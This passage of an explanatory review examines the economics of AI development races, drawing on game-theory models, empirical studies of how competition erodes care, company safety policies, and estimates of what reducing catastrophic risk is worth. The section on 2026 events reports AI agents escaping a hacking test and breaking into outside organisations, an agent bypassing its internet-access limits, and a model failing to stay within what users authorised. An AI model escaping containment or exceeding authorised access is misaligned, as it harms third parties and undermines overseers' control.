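That calculation assumes that each firm is sure the other would stop once it saw a reason to. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm fear that its rival is of a kind that never stops. What happens depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is willing. If a stop takes two years on average to come to light, the formulas give these results for the same example:

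| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| Between 9% and 17% | Two willing firms may stop at once, or may race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Two willing firms become less and less likely to race forever as trust rises |

In the middle range, two willing firms can stop on an agreed day, but neither will stop first. Above 17%, a firm that thinks its rival will probably hold out has reason to stop first. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing to stop, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4%.

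These levels of trust are low because the example is so dangerous. Suppose instead that the hazard is 15% a year, that a firm's own progress raises its profits by 10% a year, and that its rival's progress lowers them by 5%. With the same two-year delay, the formulas imply that both firms race until disaster unless each believes there is more than a 40% chance that the other is willing to stop. Firms may therefore need more trust to stop when the danger is moderate than when it is extreme, as in the game for two firms.

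Faster detection does not always help rivals stop together. Two firms might both stop on an agreed day, but each could instead carry on a little longer to make sure that the other had really stopped. When news is slow, a firm that checks remains in danger for longer. Faster news shortens that wait, so both firms may prefer to check, and then neither stops because each is waiting for proof that the other has.

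In the original example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. They can stop together at the outset if news of each other's actions takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster. Below seven months, going first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will follow soon enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if it made an existing understanding harder to keep without making either firm ready to go first. This problem disappears when trust is high.

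Two assumptions in the model are especially doubtful for AI. One is that the danger ends when development ends. A system already in use may remain dangerous, and then stopping protects a firm only from further increases in risk. Suppose that firms discount the future at 5% a year and that another year of progress would permanently add one percentage point to the yearly hazard. This would reduce a firm's value by about 20% if there was no danger before, but by only about 5% if the hazard was already 15% a year. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. If stopping leaves the existing danger in place, a high but steady danger would not stop the race.

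The other assumption is that a firm that stops cannot start again. A company that pauses training keeps its staff and computers, so it can resume, and its rivals have less reason to stop too. Yet Fudenberg and Koh note that being able to restart could also help, because each firm could stop early and threaten to resume if the other did not stop. They have not yet worked out which effect is stronger.

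### Waiting for someone else to find out

Rivals may also hold back for bad reasons. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, examines two firms that can deploy a technology now or test it privately and decide later. Private tests are imperfect, but deployment shows everyone whether the technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw it if it is not. The first firm to deploy gets a larger share of the market.

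If the firms' technologies are alike, each firm can learn a great deal about its own product from the other's deployment. Suppose that a firm would lose 3 on average by deploying early, and that learning whether the technology is safe would be worth 2.5 to each of the two firms. If one firm deployed early, the two together would gain 5 and lose 3, but the firm that deployed would lose 3 and gain only 2.5, so each waits for the other to go first, as people do with any public good.

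Choi and colleagues found that firms' decisions to deploy depend on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. At lower levels of risk, firms deploy too early to win the first mover's share of the market. At higher levels, too few deploy, because each hopes to learn from the other. When the risk is higher still, neither deploys early, as they would have agreed to do together. A premature race is also more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. If one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too, and being first is worth more when a firm will face a rival.

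Sometimes a premature race is only one of several possible outcomes, and each firm deploys early because it expects the other to. The researchers attribute this to a "fear of missing out". The situation resembles the coordination game at 20% risk, where firms can end up racing even though both would prefer to wait.

These comparisons measure outcomes by the firms' joint profits, so "too few deploy" means too few to maximize those profits. The firms bear only part of the harm, and Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, it is usually best for neither firm to deploy early. Their model also assumes that people can survive a failure and learn from it. Firms that wait for others to experiment could delay a useful medical system, but that concern doesn't apply to an experiment that might cause extinction.

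### Can states trust each other to stop?

Companies in one country can ask their government to bind them all, but governments have no higher authority to ask. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, September 2026) quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

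Bessent gave two separate reasons. He was sure that China would race, and he thought that losing would be disastrous. If he is right that China would race, the cancellation effect applies, and the danger of racing makes no difference to the US decision unless a second racer adds to that danger. If he is wrong, the outcome depends on whether the United States would stop once it could see that China had stopped.

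In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states would race to build artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work) only if they expected others to. They call this coordination game a "trust dilemma". They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. But that advantage would threaten the other side's nuclear deterrent and give it a reason to attack the project before completion. A state might also lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could gain enough power to end democracy at home.

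Stopping together is harder, however, when racing brings a military advantage. Suppose racing alone would be worth 150 to a state and leave its rival with only 10, instead of the 110 and 90 used for companies. A state would then gain by racing against a stopped rival as long as the chance of ruin was below one in three. At a 20% risk, these states therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, whereas the companies faced a coordination game.

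Katzke and Futerman could reply that the risk is much higher than that. If a state had an 80% chance of getting past each of the three dangers, it would have only a 51% chance of getting past them all. If any failure would ruin both sides, the states would again be in a coordination game. But each would have to be about two-thirds sure that the other would stop, because it would lose so much by stopping alone. Their argument is therefore stronger if they are right about how dangerous superintelligence is, but even then a lot would depend on verifying that the other state had stopped.

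They expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy. Arms control has succeeded under those conditions before, but it is less clear that AI will meet them. Companies have so far sold their most capable systems as general-purpose products, and an inspector might struggle to tell a data centre that serves customers from one that trains a more dangerous successor.

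Inspections may also make a race more dangerous. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would calm a race as long as it showed that the rival was far from deployment, but a state that learned its rival was about to finish might deploy an unsafe system of its own first. He therefore recommends combining verification with a way to share the winner's gains, so that states would have less to fear from coming second.

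## Does competition make developers less careful in practice?

In most of the race models, developers sacrifice some care to win. To find out whether real competitors do this, researchers have to compare people who have rivals with similar people who have fewer or none. They can't make this comparison among frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful and all of them have rivals. Economists have made it among car inspectors and biologists, whose mistakes are less dangerous but much easier to count.

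### Car inspections

Many governments license private garages to test whether cars are safe and clean enough to drive. The driver pays for the test and wants a pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust are not customers. A garage that fails a dirty car may lose the driver's business to a rival, including years of repair work.

In Chile, the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. They compared results for the same vehicles and the same firms before and after the government let in another competitor. The new competitor's arrival made a car nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass. The pass rate on the exhaust test rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations failed only about half as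 many cars for pollution.

Stations began passing more cars at least six months before a new competitor opened, probably to build a reputation for leniency. The increase was greatest where there had been only one firm, and further competitors made little difference.

Air pollution rose by about 20% in markets that gained a competitor. That is a large effect, given that an earlier Californian study had found that repairing cars that failed the test made no measurable difference to air quality. Road accidents did not increase, although the stations also became more lenient in the safety test. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers who learn of a fault repair it later or drive more carefully until they do. Drivers have less reason of their own to fix a dirty exhaust than bad brakes, because the exhaust mostly harms other people.

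In the researchers' model, two competing stations end up either both honest or both lenient. They share the same number of cars either way, but leniency puts their licences at risk, so both would do better to be honest. In practice, stations became lenient as soon as there were two of them. They failed to reach the outcome both should have preferred, even though their choice was much simpler than the one AI developers face.

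A larger study in New York State found much smaller effects. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations between 2007 and 2010. On average, 93% of cars passed. The researchers counted the other stations within a fifth of a mile of each one and controlled for the model, age and mileage of the cars.

| Tests | Extra passes per 10,000 for each additional station nearby |
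|---|---|
| All tests | 9 |
| At established stations | 7 |
| At stations in their first year | 29 |
| Of cars from 1996–2000 | 25 |
| Of cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |

The last two rows suggest that mechanics were cheating. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, and the rules made this easier with cars built before 2001. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. This suggests that competition for customers was the cause, since other features of crowded districts would presumably have affected these stations too.

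New stations reacted about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers, and 40% closed within a year. A new AI company struggling for customers might also be less careful than an established one, though it would also have less computing power to do damage.

Barahona and colleagues think the New York effect is small because most stations there already had plenty of competition. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they also found almost no effect. If they are right, most of the loss of care happens when the first rival enters, and a merger that reduced five competitors to four would restore little of that care.

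### Races between biologists

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores in *Race to the Bottom* to test whether competition makes scientists work faster and less carefully.

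They first predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only what was known about the protein beforehand. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Teams were 60% more likely to race each other on the more promising proteins. Scientists also finished those structures two and a half months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a normal distribution, a fall of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

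Hill and Stein allowed for the size and complexity of each protein, in case promising proteins were harder to work on, and this reduced the difference in quality by only about 10%. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they had less reason to race. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others, and the quality of their work fell less than that of other scientists. The difference between these groups and other scientists implies that competition shortened work on promising proteins by more than four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

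Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, asking 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told to assume that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, while those told to assume the opposite expected to take 17. But the first group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. For the most demanding checks, such as repeating the key experiments, the reduction was 5% to 10%. Scientists in most other fields gave similar answers. People may exaggerate their care in a survey, but a competitor can also save time in ways that do little harm.

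The prize in these races is fairly modest. An earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that a team that lost a race was only 2.6% less likely to publish its work. Competition still reduced care, which suggests that teams can become careless even without a winner-take-all prize.

Other teams later repeated many of the rushed experiments and recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work cost between $2.3bn and $6.6bn from 1971 onwards. Biologists can redo a poor first version, but developers of a technology that could cause a catastrophe may not get a second attempt.

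### Airlines short of money

Competition can also affect safety indirectly, by reducing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially if they were small. This fits the argument that owners with little left to lose take greater risks. A simpler explanation would be that badly run airlines both lose money and have accidents.

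A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, by a researcher named Madsen, found a more complicated pattern. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. The risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target, and each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Managers just short of a target may look for small savings, though Madsen doubted that they consciously cut safety to reach it.

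The two results can both be true, because an airline can make low profits year after year and still be close to its target. But they leave it unclear whether a failing company is more dangerous than one that is nearly meeting investors' expectations, and neither study measured competition itself.

### An AI race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played a game in pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company that had gone furthest won a prize of 100.

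In one version of the game, a winner who had made only unsafe choices had a 90% chance of losing all the money, and a winner who had made unsafe choices in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance. In the other two versions, the maximum chance of losing the money was 60% and 10%.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that participants' general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction.

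The payoffs may explain the first failure. Suppose two participants play nine rounds, and ignore the small payments for each round. If both always choose safely, they tie and get 50 each. In the first version, if one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that participant wins the whole prize but has a 10% risk of losing it, so the choice is worth 90 on average. In the second version, where the maximum risk is 60%, the same choice is worth 93. The first unsafe choice is therefore about equally tempting in both versions. But if both choose unsafely throughout, each can expect only 5 in the first version and 20 in the second.

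The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that participants copied their rivals. If the two were level and a participant had just chosen safely, an unsafe choice by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the participant would choose unsafely in the next round. Participants were also more likely to return to safe choices after their rival chose safely.

When both participants had just chosen safely, each step that one was behind also seemed to raise that participant's odds of choosing unsafely by about a third. The paper's title refers to this result, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for copying. It was only just statistically significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or even reversed. The researchers found the pattern only after their original predictions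 had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment with this as the prediction.

A game like this can test whether people respond to a rival as the models assume, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can see every choice. The results support the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another. But they cannot show how much danger competition adds, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe choices put only the person who made them at risk, and only if that person won the race. Unlike the participants, real companies have engineers who can object and much more time to think.

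### What AI companies have promised

AI companies say in their safety policies how they will respond to competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally included a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

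In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Under both policies, how careful a company is depends partly on what its rivals do, as a player's choice does in a coordination game. Anthropic's change also resembles a result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leading team can be more careful when its lead is larger.

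A developer that cared only about the public might still write such a clause, because stopping alone would protect nobody if its rivals would build an equally dangerous system anyway. A company that has given itself permission to weaken safeguards also may not have weakened them. The policies show that competition affects what companies will promise, but not how much extra risk the companies have taken.

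AI developers are under commercial pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above $1tn. The companies' leaders had just called for slower development, and AI shares fell that week. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a forecast of more than $7tn in spending to expand AI over five years, and argues that developers will have to outpace competitors to earn it back. They also have to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run.

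### What they did in 2026

Despite this pressure, both companies stopped some of their work during 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

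Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent bypassed the limits on its internet access. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

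These decisions show that developers sometimes delay despite competition. In Gan's main example, a developer that delays alone for a month loses about $55bn. The real pauses probably cost much less, since they were short and other work continued. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused during the same summer, so neither was alone in losing time.

The pauses are also compatible with strong competition. In Gan's model, racing developers accept a month of delay if it would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3%. Just after an escape, engineers know which flaw to fix, so a few weeks of work may reduce the hazard a lot. The same companies might still refuse a longer delay for research with uncertain benefits.

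### Why did they stop?

Customer demand could explain much of this caution. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants the agent to do what it was asked and nothing else. A model that exceeds its authority is a faulty product, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if it cared only about sales.

The companies also had reason to fear lawsuits and regulators. The victims of the break-ins were identifiable organisations, and the attacks left records. Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Unlike the victims of a slow or global harm, a hacked company knows who to blame and can afford to sue.

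Reputation is harder to separate from the other motives. Announcing a pause may help a developer reassure customers and politicians, and looking responsible is especially useful before selling shares. But the fall in AI shares suggests that investors did not welcome a general slowdown. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, still said that safety concerns would delay his company's share sale. The delay may have been a sacrifice, or he may have expected a better price once the trouble had passed.

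Some people at these companies do seem to worry about the public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and has since given talks to employees at AI companies. He told Mills that these employees continually argue over whether to stop and whether they are "the good guys". Such employees can influence a company by objecting or leaving.

These pauses followed visible failures, when a selfish company would have had much the same reasons to stop as a conscientious one. The best evidence of altruism would be a developer giving up a profitable, popular product to prevent a harm that nobody could trace to it, and none of these pauses fits that description.

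### What customers will pay for

Suppose a developer has a million business customers, and each has a 1% chance every year of losing $100,000 because an AI agent makes a mistake. A safety measure that halved this chance would save the average customer $500 a year, or $500m in total. If the measure cost $100m a year, the developer could charge for it and make a profit.

A second measure, also costing $100m, would reduce the yearly chance of a $50tn catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It would be worth $2.5bn a year to the world, five times as much as the first measure is worth to customers. But if the damage fell equally on eight billion people, the million customers would bear one eight-thousandth of it. The measure would save them about $310,000 a year in total, or 31 cents each. Each customer would still do better to free ride than to pay the 31 cents.

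Customers can also check more easily whether the first measure works. A large buyer that used the agent in 1,000 branches would see about ten costly mistakes a year without the measure and five with it. Nobody could judge the second measure by experience, because the world would have a 99.0% chance of avoiding the catastrophe over a hundred years without it and a 99.5% chance with it.

Markets therefore reward safety when buyers suffer from a product's failures and can see which products fail less. Some of what developers spend on this kind of safety also protects strangers. For example, an AI agent that reliably stays within its instructions is more useful to its owner and less likely to attack someone else's computers. The more causes everyday and catastrophic faults share, the more competition for customers protects the public.

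This fails when a developer can remove the fault that customers notice without removing its cause, as New York's mechanics did when they erased fault codes. Customers may also prefer a more dangerous product, such as a model that never refuses a request. Independent inspectors could help buyers tell which products are safer, but Mills reports doubts about the independence of some AI evaluators because of their close ties to the industry. If developers could choose among competing inspectors, an inspector might gain customers by being lenient, as Chile's stations did.

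## How much is it worth giving up to reduce the risk?

Even a society that counted the benefits of safety to everyone would limit how much it gave up for safety, because money spent on it cannot be spent on anything else, and delaying a medical technology means it saves fewer patients. To find that limit, economists put a price on small risks of death and compare it with what people would have to give up to reduce them.

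### The price of a small risk

Governments already put a price on the risk of death when they write rules for roads and pollution. They ask people what they would pay for a little more safety, or look at how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8m to prevent one expected death. This sum is called the value of a statistical life. It applies only to small risks, since most people could not pay $11.8m to avoid certain death.

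The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of preventing one death was $11.8m in 2021, according to Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* A policy that lowered every American's chance of death by 1 in 1,000 would prevent 330,000 expected deaths in a population of 330 million. That would be worth $3.9tn, about an eighth of what the country produces in a year. The department's range of $7m to $16.5m per life gives $2.3tn to $5.4tn. The official value rises with prices and incomes, so the policy would be worth more today.

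If the $1bn precaution in the earlier example halved a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone would die, it would be worth $1.9tn to the United States alone, with each life valued at $11.8m.

### The case without future generations

Longtermists argue that preventing extinction matters above all because enormous numbers of people may live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend far more on prevention even if they give those people's lives no weight.

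They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Each American then has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

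Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400bn over a decade, mostly for protection against pandemics, and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then value it on cautious assumptions:

| Step | Result |
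|---|---|
| Fall in each American's chance of death (five-ninths of 0.1 points) | 0.055 points |
| American deaths prevented, on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7m each | $1.27tn |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646bn |

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. If each life is valued at $11.8m and the discount rate is 3%, a reduction of that size would make the package worth over $8tn, more than 20 times its cost.

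The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which rests on judgement. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a great many worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. On their cautious assumptions, it breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points, which is only 3% of the risk they estimate. But if the true risk is a tenth of their estimate, the package would have to remove about a third of it to break even.

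The evidence on pandemics is firmer. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16tn, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad per century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32bn a year, which Shulman and Thornley say is more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost.

Shulman and Thornley accept that cost-benefit analysis has limits. A measure that cost $1tn and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail the cautious test for the United States alone, although a group of countries could afford to share the cost. A government that valued future people as highly as some longtermists do would spend much more. It might, for example, build permanent underground colonies and cut pensions to pay for them. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would reject such a policy, and that following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would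 reduce existential risk by almost as much.

### Trading growth against survival

Shulman and Thornley's package costs money but does not hold back any technology. The choice is harder when the same technology creates both the danger and the benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones examines how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth.

In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones values a year of an average American's life at $250,000, about six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the risk is worth taking. But as people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. They should stop using AI once a year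 of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon they reach that point depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare. With γ at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare has an upper limit.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
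|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead, even the first year brings a loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%, so people should not start at all, whatever the value of γ.

In the second model, the danger comes all at once when society adopts AI. Jones calculates the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

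| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, Jones's figures imply that unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better. If life is worth 6 today and could be worth at most 7, people should accept no more than a 1 in 7 chance of losing it in exchange for that wealth. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring part of the improvement anyway, which reduces the limit from about 14% to 7%.

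The figures in the last column are much higher because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra wealth does. Cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people can weigh one chance of dying directly against another. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but raises it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because all the later generations would live longer too.

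Jones points out that his model treats the death of a tenth of the population as no worse than a 10% chance of extinction, which many people would dispute. The model also leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. With his figures and γ at 2, a year's delay does about as much harm as adding 0.7 percentage points to the risk, mostly because some people who could have lived longer would die in the meantime. So even a society that would accept a 29% risk in a now-or-never choice should wait if another year of safety work would cut the risk by more than 0.7 points.

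### How much to spend on safety

A second paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway and looks for the best amount to spend on making it safer. Jones gives no weight to future generations and sets γ at 2. He also runs ten million simulations with other inputs drawn at random:

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
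|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life | $10m | $5m–$15m |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The average across the simulations is 8.1%, and the best amount is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. In 33% of the simulations, the best amount is zero because the risk is so small or so hard to reduce that even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1% and the other inputs stay at their baseline. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of American GDP at more than $310bn a year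 and said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The 8.1% is an average of the best answers for many different worlds. A government would not know which of those worlds it was in, and the best single answer under that uncertainty could be higher or lower than 8.1%.

A more serious problem is that the results look too high given the value of life they assume. By Jones's own figures, eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and eliminate only two-thirds of that risk. This appears to be because the model compares the safety gained from ten years of spending with the consumption lost in only one year.

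If we count the cost of all ten years, the same equations give these results:

| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% |

Spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones also cites AI researchers' median estimates of 5–10%, which could still justify very large spending. But that case depends on the risk being higher than the 1% in his baseline, or on measures working better than he assumes.

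Shulman and Thornley assume that prevention works much better than it does in Jones's baseline, where $400bn would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. They expect at least 0.1 points from the same sum, though their package covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. This difference is so large that it matters more than any dispute over the value of a life.

### The case for going faster

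Developers also ignore their users' gains, so markets may produce too little technology as well as too much risk. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the late 1940s, with most of the rest going to customers.

If the developer's $10bn profit in the earlier example were only 2% of the total benefit, the project would be worth $500bn before counting the risk, and the expected loss of $50bn would no longer be a reason to stop it. The precaution would still be worth buying, because it would prevent just as much harm as before. The small share that innovators capture is therefore an argument against blocking a technology, but not against making it safer. The 2% figure is also an average for ordinary innovations. In a race, however, much of a developer's reward for speed is profit that its rivals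 would otherwise have earned, which is no gain to society.

Faster growth might make humanity safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a world where the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is. If humanity had to live through a century of dangerous technology, with a 0.2% chance of extinction each year, before finding lasting protection, its total risk would be 18%. Developing everything twice as fast would shorten the dangerous period to 50 years and reduce the risk to 9.5%. If humanity stopped advancing partway through and stayed there, extinction would eventually be almost certain.

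Wealth is a second reason to give up consumption for safety. In the main model, a society can reduce the danger by consuming less than it could. Suppose that doubling the level of technology doubles the danger, but that halving the share of output people consume cuts the danger to a quarter. A society whose technology has doubled could then halve the share it consumes, consume as much as before and face half the risk. People who value extra consumption little will be willing to make that exchange. Danger may therefore rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research on alternative energy was such a shift towards safety.

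The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the argument, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. According to *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, he objected that the argument tied the danger to consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. In the 2024 version, technology raises the danger directly, and the result still holds if people place a low enough value on extra consumption and policy responds well.

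Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention two other limits. Some dangers come from developing something new, such as through a risky experiment, rather than from living with it afterwards. Running a fixed list of experiments sooner doesn't change their total risk. A later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that faster growth raises this kind of risk if running more experiments at once makes each of them more dangerous. Even so, the 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

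The other limit, which matters more for AI, is that the argument applies only to speeding up every technology equally, including the protective ones. If dangerous technology accelerates while safety improves on a fixed schedule, the total risk can rise. In one of the paper's examples, this reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. A race to build more capable AI could have a similar effect if safety research did not keep up.

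### When waiting is better

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about how fast to adopt a new technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the technology has a 20% chance of having seriously harmful uses. If it does, the harm is discovered after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology by then cannot give it up. They suggest language models in schools as a possible case, since schools might be unable to stop using the models even after learning that they harmed students.

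Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. After 20 such years, the 20% chance has fallen to about 8%. The best policy is to start with the least dangerous uses and extend the technology to others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the economy grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, and almost 60 years if growth with the new one is 3.8%.

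Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so they conclude that such a technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth also places more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. In industries where the possible damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

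The conclusion depends mainly on two assumptions, that some harm is irreversible and that society learns about the danger without having to use the technology. To see why, suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case it is worth $30tn, including $5tn in the first five years. Otherwise it brings no benefit and does $100tn of irreversible harm. The first column of results below assumes that everyone will know the truth after five years, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The second also assumes that people can then abandon a harmful technology after only $5tn of damage. The third assumes that the harm is irreversible, as in the first, but that people learn the truth only by using the technology.

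| Choice | Irreversible harm, time reveals the truth | Reversible harm, time reveals the truth | Irreversible harm, only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | $4tn | $23tn | $4tn |
| Wait five years | $20tn | $20tn | 0 |
| Try it in a tenth of the economy first | $18.4tn | $20.3tn | $18.4tn |

Waiting is best in the first case and immediate adoption in the second. In the third, a small trial is best because waiting teaches people nothing. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach society about the dangers and that this could justify experiments in a few industries. But a small trial helps only if the harm it can do is also small. An engineered virus or an AI system beyond human control could spread from a single laboratory.

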